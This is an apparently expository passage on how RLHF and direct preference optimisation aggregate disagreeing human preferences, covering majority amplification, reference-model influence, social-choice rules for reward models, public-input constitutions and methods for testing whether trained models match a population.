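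In the three-request example, 60% of people want the full medical answer, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it ln 1.5 higher than the other reply. The policy's odds of giving the full answer are then the reference model's odds times 1.5^(1/β). If the reference model gives both replies equally often, the policy gives the full answer 60% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the policy gives the full answer 98.3% of the time.

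| Share of people who prefer A | A's probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 59.9% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 84.5% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 98.8% | Over 99.99% |

These values of β are for scores that reproduce the annotators' choices. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so we can't tell from β alone how strongly a developer's training favours majorities.

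*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that, without any penalty, the policy always gives the highest-scoring response. A tiny change in annotators' opinions can therefore switch it from one response to the other. The penalty makes this switch gradual. At β = 0.1, if support for response A rises from 49% to 51%, the probability that the policy gives A rises from 40% to 60%.

Sampling errors grow in the same way. Near an even split, each percentage point of error in the estimated support for an option changes the policy's probability of choosing it by about 1/β percentage points. If 49% of the public wants A but 52% of the sample does, a policy with β = 0.1 chooses A 69% of the time instead of 40%.

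Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model but has the same problem. It scores each response as β × ln(policy probability / reference probability) and adjusts the policy until these scores fit the annotators' choices. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, this leads to the same formula and so to the same amplification. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* adds that the implied score is undefined for responses the reference model never gives, and poorly calibrated for those it rarely gives. Some newer methods therefore use no reference model or average over several.

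### The influence of the starting model

The result depends on the reference model, which the annotators did not choose. Suppose it gives the full medical answer only 1% of the time and the referral 99% of the time. After training on the same 60–40 preferences, the policy gives the full answer 1.5% of the time at β = 1 and 37% at β = 0.1, so in both cases it still gives the referral more often, although the majority preferred the full answer.

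Xiao and colleagues show that the policy matches the annotators' split when β is 1 and the reference model favours neither reply. Real reference models are never that balanced. If the reference model never gives a reply, the trained policy won't either, however many annotators prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* uses the term for training without a penalty, where the policy gives only the highest-scoring reply. Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with other common measures of distance does not remove the reference model's influence.

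To see how lopsided reference models are, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually assigned one response in a pair a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect length is part of the reason. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it shrinks rapidly as the text gets longer.

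The experiment compared exact texts, so it doesn't show that the models ignore minority opinions. Suppose a model gives a referral half the time, always in the same words, and a full answer the other half, in 1,000 equally likely wordings. Each wording of the full answer is then 1,000 times less likely than the referral, although the model gives both kinds of reply equally often. If all wordings of the same kind of reply get the same score, the formula also applies to kinds of reply, and neither kind starts with an advantage in this example. To find out whose views the reference model favours, a developer therefore has to group responses by what they recommend.

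### Should a majority become near-certain?

Population utility is higher when a policy almost always gives the answer the majority prefers. If 60% of the public prefers the full answer and 40% does not, a policy that gives it 98.3% of the time agrees with a randomly chosen person 59.7% of the time, compared with 52% for a policy that matches the split. Amplifying the majority's preference also makes sense when the minority is mistaken. If 60% of annotators recognise the correct dosage, a model that matched the split would recommend the wrong one to 40% of patients.

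Amplifying the majority's preference is harder to defend when people want different things. At β = 0.1, the 40% who want a referral get one less than 2% of the time, so the preference of a modest majority in the sample becomes close to a rule for every user. Developers set the penalty to guard against errors in the reward model, but it also determines how often a minority gets what it wants, so a developer could make this decision without noticing.

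Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that exaggerates majorities could mislead it. But a model that reports the percentages would serve the chain better than one that recommends each dish at random in those proportions. The example is therefore a good argument for describing disagreement accurately but a weaker one for varying the reply, which benefits a minority only if its members sometimes want to receive the less common reply themselves.

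### Matching the annotators' split

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a reward for variety. Training then maximises

average score − average of ln(policy probability)

The second term is the policy's entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^score. If there are two responses and one scores ln 1.5 higher, the policy therefore gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, regardless of their probabilities under the reference model.

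When Xiao and colleagues tried this on OPT-1.3B, the model produced nonsense. Its perplexity, a measure of how unnatural a text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. Meaningless texts vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and the reward model had not learned to reject all the meaningless ones. The researchers therefore applied the reward for variety only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. In theory, the policy then matches the reward model's preferences among the likely responses.

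In their experiments, the divergence between each policy's preferences and its reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where zero would be a perfect match. These figures don't show how well either the policy or the reward model represents the annotators. Both language models are also small and several years old.

The method also matches the split between any two exact texts, so an answer's probability depends on how many likely wordings each answer has. Suppose there is one likely wording of the full medical answer and ten of the referral. If the full answer leads each referral by ln 1.5, its probability is 1.5 / (1.5 + 10) = 13%, although 60% of people prefer it. As with the proportional rule of Kim and colleagues, the developer would first need to group similar responses.

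To apply their rule to a language model, Kim and colleagues train one model to estimate each reply's worst head-to-head result, then fit the policy to those estimates. This takes about as much computation as standard training and more than direct preference optimisation. The result is also hard to check, because someone has to sort the language model's free-form answers into groups. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the method on a small artificial dataset, where researchers can read the probabilities directly.

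Stopping training early is a cruder option. It limits amplification because the policy hasn't yet reached its target, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the target itself is still skewed. The final policy then depends on the reference model and on when the developer stopped training.

### What the reward model can express

A policy can only follow preferences that the reward model can represent. In the three-request example, training can produce only AAA, BBB and ABB. A very simple reward model would have this effect if it rated each reply's boldness and gave higher scores to replies closer to a target level.

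| Request | Boldness of A | Boldness of B | Target at which A wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical question | 2 | 0 | Above 1 |
| Political question | 6 | 0 | Above 3 |
| Crude joke | 6 | 0 | Above 3 |

Training can adjust only the target. A target below 1 gives BBB, one between 1 and 3 gives ABB, and one above 3 gives AAA. No target gives ABA, because this reward model can't distinguish a joke from a political opinion.

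Real reward models use many more features, but similar restrictions can have surprising effects. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. Each person ranks the responses using their own weights, but the developer has to choose one set of weights for everybody. The paper tests rules for making this choice against two requirements, Pareto efficiency (which it calls Pareto optimality) and pairwise majority consistency. The second requires that if some set of weights produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, the rule chooses that ranking.

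They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit fails both, as does every other rule in a broad family of rules that minimise a convex loss. More data wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the rule has everyone's complete ranking. The following example uses their construction with invented numbers. It has six replies to a medical question, and the features measure how much more thorough and how much warmer each reply is than a plain referral.

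| Reply | Thoroughness | Warmth | Value to 60% of people | Value to the other 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answer | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| Long answer, slightly trimmed | 1.99 | 1 | 5.99 | −1.99 |
| Short answer | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Short answer, slightly trimmed | 0.99 | 1 | 4.99 | −0.99 |
| Kinder referral | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Plain referral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The larger group gives thoroughness a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 4. The smaller group wants brevity, so it gives thoroughness a weight of −1 and ignores warmth. Everyone prefers the kinder referral to the plain one, the larger group because it is warmer and the smaller group because it is briefer. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the comparisons gives thoroughness a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of about 0.01, so the kinder referral scores about 0.003 less than the plain one.

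The fit goes wrong because most comparisons are between long answers, short answers and referrals. Each of these pairs has the same 60–40 split, and the best compromise is to space the three kinds of reply evenly. Thoroughness alone can produce this spacing, so warmth gets almost no weight. The two referrals have such similar features that ranking them in the wrong order barely increases the loss.

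In this example, the mistake is too small to matter much. Even at β = 0.1, a policy that started from an even split would give the kinder referral 49% of the time and the plain one 51%. The theorem shows that the standard fit can contradict a unanimous preference, but not how often or how seriously. Without restrictions on the scores, the fit follows the Borda count and never makes this mistake when all pairs appear equally often.

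### Protecting unanimous preferences

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting the reward model only to the majority's choice on each pair guarantees pairwise majority consistency. However, any rule that uses only the majority's choices can still violate Pareto optimality. Sometimes no set of weights can match every majority, so the rule has to overrule at least one. Because it counts a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, it may overrule the unanimous one.

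Qiu's majority vote mechanism has a similar weakness. If each comparison is an issue and all issues count equally, the mechanism follows what voting theorists call the Kemeny rule, choosing the available ranking that agrees with the most judgements. Ge and colleagues show that this rule can overrule a unanimous preference once the weights restrict the available rankings. This is consistent with Qiu's result, which uses a narrower version of Pareto efficiency that doesn't apply if putting the kinder referral first also requires changing the order of other replies.

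Ge and colleagues' alternative is a version of Copeland's rule that works as follows.

1. Exclude every set of weights that overrules a unanimous preference.
2. Among the responses that the remaining weights can put first, choose the one that beats the most rivals in majority votes.
3. Keep that response in first place, fill second place in the same way, and continue down the ranking.

Some weights always remain after the first step, because each person's own weights respect every unanimous preference. The rule meets both requirements. In addition, a response that most people rank first always wins, and moving the winner up someone's ranking never makes it lose. In the example, the majority's ranking is available and respects the unanimous preference, so the rule chooses it and puts the kinder referral above the plain one.

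A computer can apply the rule efficiently by solving a series of small optimisation problems. The only inputs it needs are which preferences are unanimous and which side has the majority on each pair. But a sample can't establish unanimity with certainty. If 90% of the population prefers one reply, 20 people drawn at random will all prefer it about 12% of the time. A developer might then treat a majority as unanimous and wrongly exclude some weights.

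Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and did not set out to outperform existing methods. Their model also fixes the features in advance, whereas developers usually train a reward model's features and scores together.

### Richer features

Dong and colleagues ask what happens when the features change. They measure a reward model's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts annotators' choices than a perfect predictor would. They prove that

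excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical when they have the same features. The loss of agreement comes from forcing the remaining preferences into a single set of scores, which can't reproduce a majority cycle.

Their example has three responses in a cycle, in which each beats the next by two to one. If the features distinguish all three, the embedding loss is zero. The best-fitting scores are equal, because each response wins one comparison and loses the other by the same margin. The model therefore predicts a 50% chance for every choice, although the preferred response in each pair wins two thirds of the time. The excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison, all of it agreement cost.

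Now suppose the model has only one feature, which is the same for two of the responses. The third response beats one of them by two to one and loses to the other by two to one, so on average it ties with the pair. The feature hides the cycle, so the agreement cost is zero. But the model still predicts 50% for every choice, so the excess loss is still 0.057, all of it now embedding loss.

Dong and colleagues prove that the embedding loss can't increase when new features preserve all the old distinctions. For the agreement cost, they prove only that a lower bound can't decrease, but the cost itself might decrease. The same decomposition applies to direct preference optimisation.

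In their experiments with simulated preferences and people's opinions of jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added features. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, so they conclude that a reward model's features can be too rich.

That conclusion needs caution because, if richer features preserve every old distinction, a reward model that uses them can assign exactly the same scores as before. The best achievable fit therefore can't get worse. If the total rises, the procedure has probably failed to find the best scores for the richer features, which is a practical problem rather than an unavoidable result of disagreement. Finite samples are another reason for caution, because more features allow more profiles, which require more answers. Dong and colleagues' theorems assume that the developer knows exactly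 how annotators are split on every pair.

The paper also examines repeated training, in which each new policy supplies the responses for the next round. In its model, each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows with its score. More rounds are not guaranteed to reduce the embedding error or the chance of meeting a cycle. The process can settle only when all the responses still in use have the same score, so that the reward model no longer ranks them.

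Such rounds can also amplify a majority. If the full medical answer keeps its lead of ln 1.5 and each round multiplies its odds by 1.5, ten rounds take it from 50% to 98.3%. A single round of standard training at β = 0.1 gives the same result. Mild settings can therefore still add up to a strong effect if each round starts from the previous round's policy.

### Letting the public choose principles

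A developer can learn from comparisons which reply people prefer, but not why. The developer can instead ask people to vote on general principles, such as "the AI should not take political sides", and train the model to apply them. This requires far fewer answers, and anyone can read the resulting principles. But the person or system that interprets the principles then makes most of the decisions about actual replies.

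Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. A language model criticises and rewrites its own replies according to the principles, then judges which of two replies follows them better. These judgements replace annotators' comparisons. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write a constitution.

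Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes a project whose organisers asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. The organisers wanted the sample to be roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for public consultation, to vote on existing rules or add their own. Unlike annotators who compare prepared replies, they had some control over the questions as well as the answers.

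Polis groups participants who vote alike, so organisers can see whether a rule has support across different groups. This can change which rules look best. If one group makes up 70% of participants and another 30%, a rule can have 70% support overall without any support from the smaller group.

| Rule | Support in the larger group | Support in the smaller group | Overall support | Product of the two groups' support |
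| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State a view on political questions | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 |
| Present several political views | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

A simple count favours stating one view, while multiplying the groups' levels of support favours presenting several. Multiplying gives a small group considerable protection, because a rule that one group strongly dislikes scores low however popular it is elsewhere. It also favours uncontroversial rules, which may offer little guidance on the requests that divide people.

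Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public's principles partly matched Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic then trained a new model on the public's version. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, present the project as a complete process, from choosing a population and collecting principles to training and evaluating a model. They argue that developers should not be the only people who decide how language models behave.

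The project showed that a developer can use public votes to train a model. But people can support a principle without supporting the behaviour it produces. Suppose 80% of people approve of "respect the user's right to information" and 80% approve of "avoid giving risky medical advice". On the medical question, the first principle favours the full answer and the second favours the referral. The votes don't show which principle should prevail, so the model that applies the constitution has to decide. It could choose the referral every time, even if 60% of people would prefer the full answer. To detect this, the developer has to ask people about the replies themselves.

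### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI wrote the rules first and consulted the public afterwards. The first draft, released in May 2024, drew on the company's existing documentation, research and experience, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). OpenAI then ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people before its larger survey, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

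OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey that asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec and found that they largely agreed with it. It adopted some changes to the Spec based on the disagreements.

This gives the existing text an advantage, much as the penalty in training favours the reference model. A rule stays in place unless OpenAI decides that the public's disagreement justifies a change. In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence about the community's views, while OpenAI kept the authority to decide. If OpenAI had asked people to write the rules from scratch, they might have chosen different ones, even if they found most of the existing rules acceptable.

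General agreement is also weak evidence of what particular groups think. If a developer sampled 1,000 people worldwide in proportion to each country's population, about 40 would live in the United States, and the margin of error for their views would be more than 15 percentage points.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company uses the document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so a change to the Spec can affect the model in several ways. In preliminary tests before the 2025 survey, OpenAI found that its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system of the previous May had. It attributed most of the improvement to better alignment, though some may have come from changes to the rules. These tests measured how closely models followed the document, so if the document is unrepresentative, a model could improve on them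 while moving away from what the public wants.

### Combining people's answers with AI feedback

A developer can combine annotators' preferences with written rules, for example by training one reward model on both human comparisons and an AI system's judgements of which reply follows the rules. The proportion of each determines how much influence the annotators have. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 human judgements of the medical question and 90,000 AI judgements. The annotators prefer the full answer by 60 to 40, but the AI system always chooses the referral because of a company rule, so 94% of the combined judgements favour the referral.

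The full answer then wins 6,000 of the 100,000 comparisons, or 6%. If the policy initially gives the full answer and the referral equally often, after training it gives the full answer 6% of the time at β = 1 and almost never at β = 0.1. The developer could truthfully say that it had consulted a representative sample and trained on every answer, although the annotators had hardly any effect on the result. Counting each human judgement nine times would give the human and AI judgements equal total weight, but the full answer would still win only 30% of the weighted comparisons. Because only 60% of the human judgements favour the full answer, they would need more than five sixths of the total weight for it to win a majority against an AI system that always chooses the referral.

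## Testing whether the trained system matches the population

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that they kept out of training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) follows common practice in defining accuracy as the share of those comparisons in which the model scores the annotator's choice higher, with ties counting half. This measure does not depend on who made the comparisons, so a model can get a high score by learning the tastes of a few annotators. To find out whether the model matches a population, a developer needs answers from people who had no part in its training, on questions that were not in the training data.

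### New people

Suppose 60% of the public wants the full medical answer and the rest prefer a referral, but only 18 of a developer's 40 annotators want the full answer. A random sample of 40 people would include 18 or fewer who want it about 4% of the time. The developer sets aside a tenth of the annotators' comparisons for testing and trains on the rest. The model learns to give referrals, which matches about 55% of the answers in the test set because the same 40 people supplied them. New people drawn from the public would agree with the model 40% of the time. A larger test set from the same annotators would make the 55% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 40%.

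The developer should therefore divide the annotators into training and test groups before training, and keep all of a person's answers in the same group. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, distinguish between predicting new choices by known annotators and predicting the choices of new people. They prove an upper bound on the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on the whole population. More comparisons from the same people lower this bound only up to a point, as with the effective sample size, and it shrinks to zero only as the number of annotators grows.

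Some tests on "unseen users" measure how well a model adapts to each new user, rather than whether it matches the population. In *LoRe* (2025), a method for personalising reward models, each new user first supplies a few labelled comparisons, from which the model learns that user's tastes. Barreto and colleagues do the same with 500 simulated users. A developer testing a single policy for everybody should give the model none of the test group's answers.

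A test group held out from an annotator pool lacks the same kinds of people as the pool, so at least some of the test group should come from elsewhere. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend sampling from the product's actual users. They had to choose between two filters for a company's chatbot. The filters agreed little more than chance would predict on 7,795 questions from PRISM. Eighty people with a similar background to the users judged 50 questions that only the stricter filter had flagged. They thought most called for a subjective or value-based response, so Kraus and Kroll preferred the stricter filter. But they didn't ask the participants whether the filter should block these questions, and someone can think a question about abortion is subjective and still want the chatbot to answer it.

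### New prompts and different responses

Holding out both people and prompts gives four tests.

| | Prompts used in training | New prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training annotators | Did the model fit its data? | Does it generalise to new questions? |
| New people | Do its annotators resemble other people? | Does it match the population? |

Only the bottom-right test estimates population utility, and the other three help explain a poor result. PRISM can't be used for the bottom-left test, because holding out a person also holds out that person's prompts. Community Alignment can be used for it, but only with the prompts that several people judged. Different wordings of the same request should go on the same side of the split, because otherwise some of the "new" prompts will repeat requests from the training data.

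The choice of responses in the test also matters. Zhang and colleagues examined the sets of four responses that developers typically show annotators. They used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. When models wrote the four responses independently, only 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% a survival one. Asking a single model for four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

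Models fine-tuned towards a given value on the usual kind of responses beat the original model only about half the time, compared with roughly 70–90% when the responses were more varied. GPT-4o, not people, chose the winners. A test that uses the usual kind of responses has the same gap as the training data. People who want a traditional reply never see one, so their choices can't show that the model fails them. The developer should add some deliberately varied responses to the test.

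### Agreement by group

An overall agreement of 62% could mean that the model agrees with everyone 62% of the time. It could also mean 74% for a group that makes up 70% of the population and 34% for the remaining 30%:

0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.62

On questions with two answers, the model agrees with the smaller group 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Breaking the agreement figure down by age or country shows differences only between groups that the developer recorded. To look for others, the developer can split each person's test answers into two halves and measure agreement on each. If the same people have low agreement on both halves, the model consistently matches their answers poorly, even if no demographic label identifies them.

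Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and 95% intervals, about one interval will miss the true figure by chance. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) therefore corrects its limits for 42 combinations of group and candidate model.

### The ceiling

When people disagree, no single policy can agree with all of them. On questions with two answers, the best it can do is give the majority's answer every time:

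ceiling = Σ (weight of issue i) × (share of people on the larger side of issue i)

In the three-request example, the ceiling is 0.63, which ABA reaches. A model that follows ABB scores 0.59, which is low compared with 1 but more than two thirds of the way from chance (0.5) to the ceiling. Barreto and colleagues point out that a model that knows who is asking can exceed this ceiling by giving different people different answers.

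Disagreement within a group also limits how closely the model can match it. If 90% of the smaller group agrees on the answer to each question, the model could reach 90% agreement, so 34% is a serious failure. If the group is evenly split on every question, agreement will be 50% whichever answers the model gives.

Estimating the ceiling takes several answers per prompt, and the obvious method, which measures the share of annotators in the majority, overestimates it. If ten people answer each prompt by tossing a coin, the larger side will contain 62% of them on average, although the true ceiling is 50%. A safer method finds the majority among nine of the ten, checks whether the tenth agrees, and repeats this with each person as the tenth. For coin-tossers, it gives 50% on average. For a population split 60–40, it gives about 55% and the obvious method about 65%, so reporting both gives a range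 that contains the true 60%. Annotators who contradict themselves also lower the ceiling, because even a perfect model can't predict their slips.

### Intervals from resampling people

Suppose 300 test participants give 20 answers each, and the model matches 62% of the 6,000 answers. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be 1.2 percentage points. But if the model matches 74% of answers for 70% of the participants and 34% for the rest, the true margin is about 2.4 points. The bootstrap is the usual way to account for this variation between participants.

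1. Draw 300 people at random from the 300 participants, putting each back after the draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers of each person drawn, and recalculate the agreement.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The same draws give intervals for a group's agreement, the gap between two groups, or the difference between two models. For the ceiling, the developer has to keep all copies of a person on the same side when separating the nine from the tenth, so that a person's answers aren't used to predict those same answers.

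Resampling only people treats the prompts as fixed. For results that also generalise to new prompts, the developer should resample both people and prompts, as *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* does for one of its datasets. For another, it resamples individual comparisons and acknowledges that this does not account for repeated answers from the same participant. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that allowing for differences between raters made apparent differences between models less statistically significant. Its method requires an identifier for each rater, which public datasets often omit.

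The best way to divide an annotation budget between items and raters depends on the measure used to compare models. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), telling two models apart by their average error took at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. When the measure was which model won more items, having more items with fewer raters on each worked better.

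None of these intervals accounts for chance in which annotators were selected for training. To measure that, the developer has to train again on a different set of annotators and see how much the results change.

### The policy's own responses

A reward model can predict new people's choices well, yet training on it can still produce a policy they dislike. Training can exploit the reward model's errors, favour replies the starting model was already likely to give, or make the policy almost always give a reply that only a narrow majority prefers. The developer therefore has to test the policy itself. It can sample several responses to each new prompt and ask new people to compare them with the starting model's responses, shown in random order and without labels. It should also count how often the policy gives the full answer and how often it gives the referral.

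*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) shows that a judge whose scores look accurate can still choose poorly between responses. The paper used a language model to pick the best of four similar responses. Within a prompt, the model's scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with quality, and its picks achieved 21% of the possible improvement. Across a whole dataset, a judge can look much more accurate than this just by recognising which prompts are easy. Reward models can have the same weakness, so *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of 1,097 items, tests both whether they rank pairs correctly and whether they pick the best of several responses.

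### Whose opinions models reflect

Researchers have mostly used opinion surveys to study whether models match a population. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, and Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), GlobalOpinionQA combines 353 questions from the World Values Survey with 2,203 from Pew. Both teams compared models' answers with those of different groups. Santurkar and colleagues found that models disproportionately reflected left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. Durmus and colleagues found that gaps remained even when they told a model which country to represent.

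More recent models still lean in a particular direction. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three models with World Values Survey respondents in the same countries and found all three more individualist. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.92 points for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the gap could come from scoring models and people in different ways, but that would not explain why Gemini's gap is about half the size of the others.

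Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on everyday requests instead of survey questions. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, and the paper reports that they align with only 41% of human preferences. To get this figure, the researchers took the lowest score any model reached on each dimension and counted the people at or above both, rather than measuring how often people agreed with the models' replies. The figure is generous to the models because it counts a person as represented even if most of the models are far from that person's position.

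For reward models, Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, converted the scores that seven open models gave to each survey answer into percentages. Her measure is

alignment = 1 − (distance between the model's and the group's percentages) / (largest possible distance)

averaged over questions. Alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the model. The models ranked groups in a similar order, though, with an average correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. They were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, which is almost the reverse of the 2023 result for language models. Instructing them to answer as a member of a given group made little difference. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may differ.

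High alignment on this measure can be misleading. If a group splits 60–40, a model that gives both answers equal probability has an alignment of 0.9, while one that always gives the majority's answer has only 0.6. On population utility, the first model scores 0.5 and the second 0.6. A model with no opinions can also appear to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that, of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-best match for one model because Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly. The same effect might explain some of Elle's group rankings.

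A reward model's values may come from its base model rather than its annotators. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. The difference appeared even between models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. It also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, and it was surprisingly durable as they added more. One-word answers differ greatly from ordinary conversation, but the finding suggests that it would be useful to train a reward model on the same comparisons with a second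 base model and check whether its values change.

### Do survey answers predict behaviour?

A model's answers to survey questions may be weak evidence of how it replies to users. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions about values in 30 wordings. For 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, variation from wording and random sampling was larger than the typical difference between models. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on a standard map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries.

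*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what the models did. A model's own answers were only weakly related to its behaviour (0.24), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (0.35). The paper cites earlier research with mixed results, including studies in which stated values predicted behaviour in particular settings.

These results weaken precise claims about a single model more than they weaken the general finding. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell in its self-expressive half. Their test compares noise with the differences between models, so it can't show that a lean shared by all the models isn't real. Zhang and colleagues found a similar lean in replies to ordinary requests rather than survey questions.

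Researchers can study real conversations instead of asking models survey questions, but different models may receive different requests. *Values in the Wild* (2025) found that Claude 3 Opus strongly supported users' values in 43.8% of the conversations sampled, compared with about 28% for two Sonnet models. People used Opus more for academic writing and fiction, though, so the requests may explain the difference. Giving every model the same realistic prompts and having new people judge the replies avoids both survey questions and differences in requests.

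Simulated people are far too inaccurate to replace the test group, though they may help a developer choose which questions to test. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of about 79–83% of the differences between groups in recent surveys. But when GPT-6-sol simulated 640 individual people in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), their answers differed from the real population's by 31 percentage points on average, no better than with the much older GPT-4.1-mini. Models seem to estimate a group's percentages more accurately than they simulate its members one by one. *Speak vs. Know* likewise found that the percentages a model states are closer to human opinion than the probabilities it assigns to its own answers.

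### From symptoms to causes

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good agreement with the training annotators, poor with new people from the same pool | Too few annotators | Recruit more people and ask each of them less |
| Good agreement with the pool, poor with people recruited another way | The pool leaves out part of the population | Change the recruitment, since weighting can't replace missing people |
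| Good agreement on training prompts, poor on new ones | Too few prompts, or too narrow a range | Collect answers on more subjects |
| Poor agreement with one group, far below its own ceiling | The sample has too few of its members, the responses omit what they want, or the majority outvotes them | Check the sample and the responses first, then reconsider the voting rule |
| Modest agreement with everyone, close to the ceiling | Opinion is divided | Offer several versions, because a better single policy would gain little |
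| The same lean after training on different annotators | The base model | Fit the same data on another base model |
| The reward model agrees with new people, but the policy doesn't | Policy training exploits errors, favours the starting model or amplifies majorities | Change the penalty and collect comparisons of the policy's own responses |
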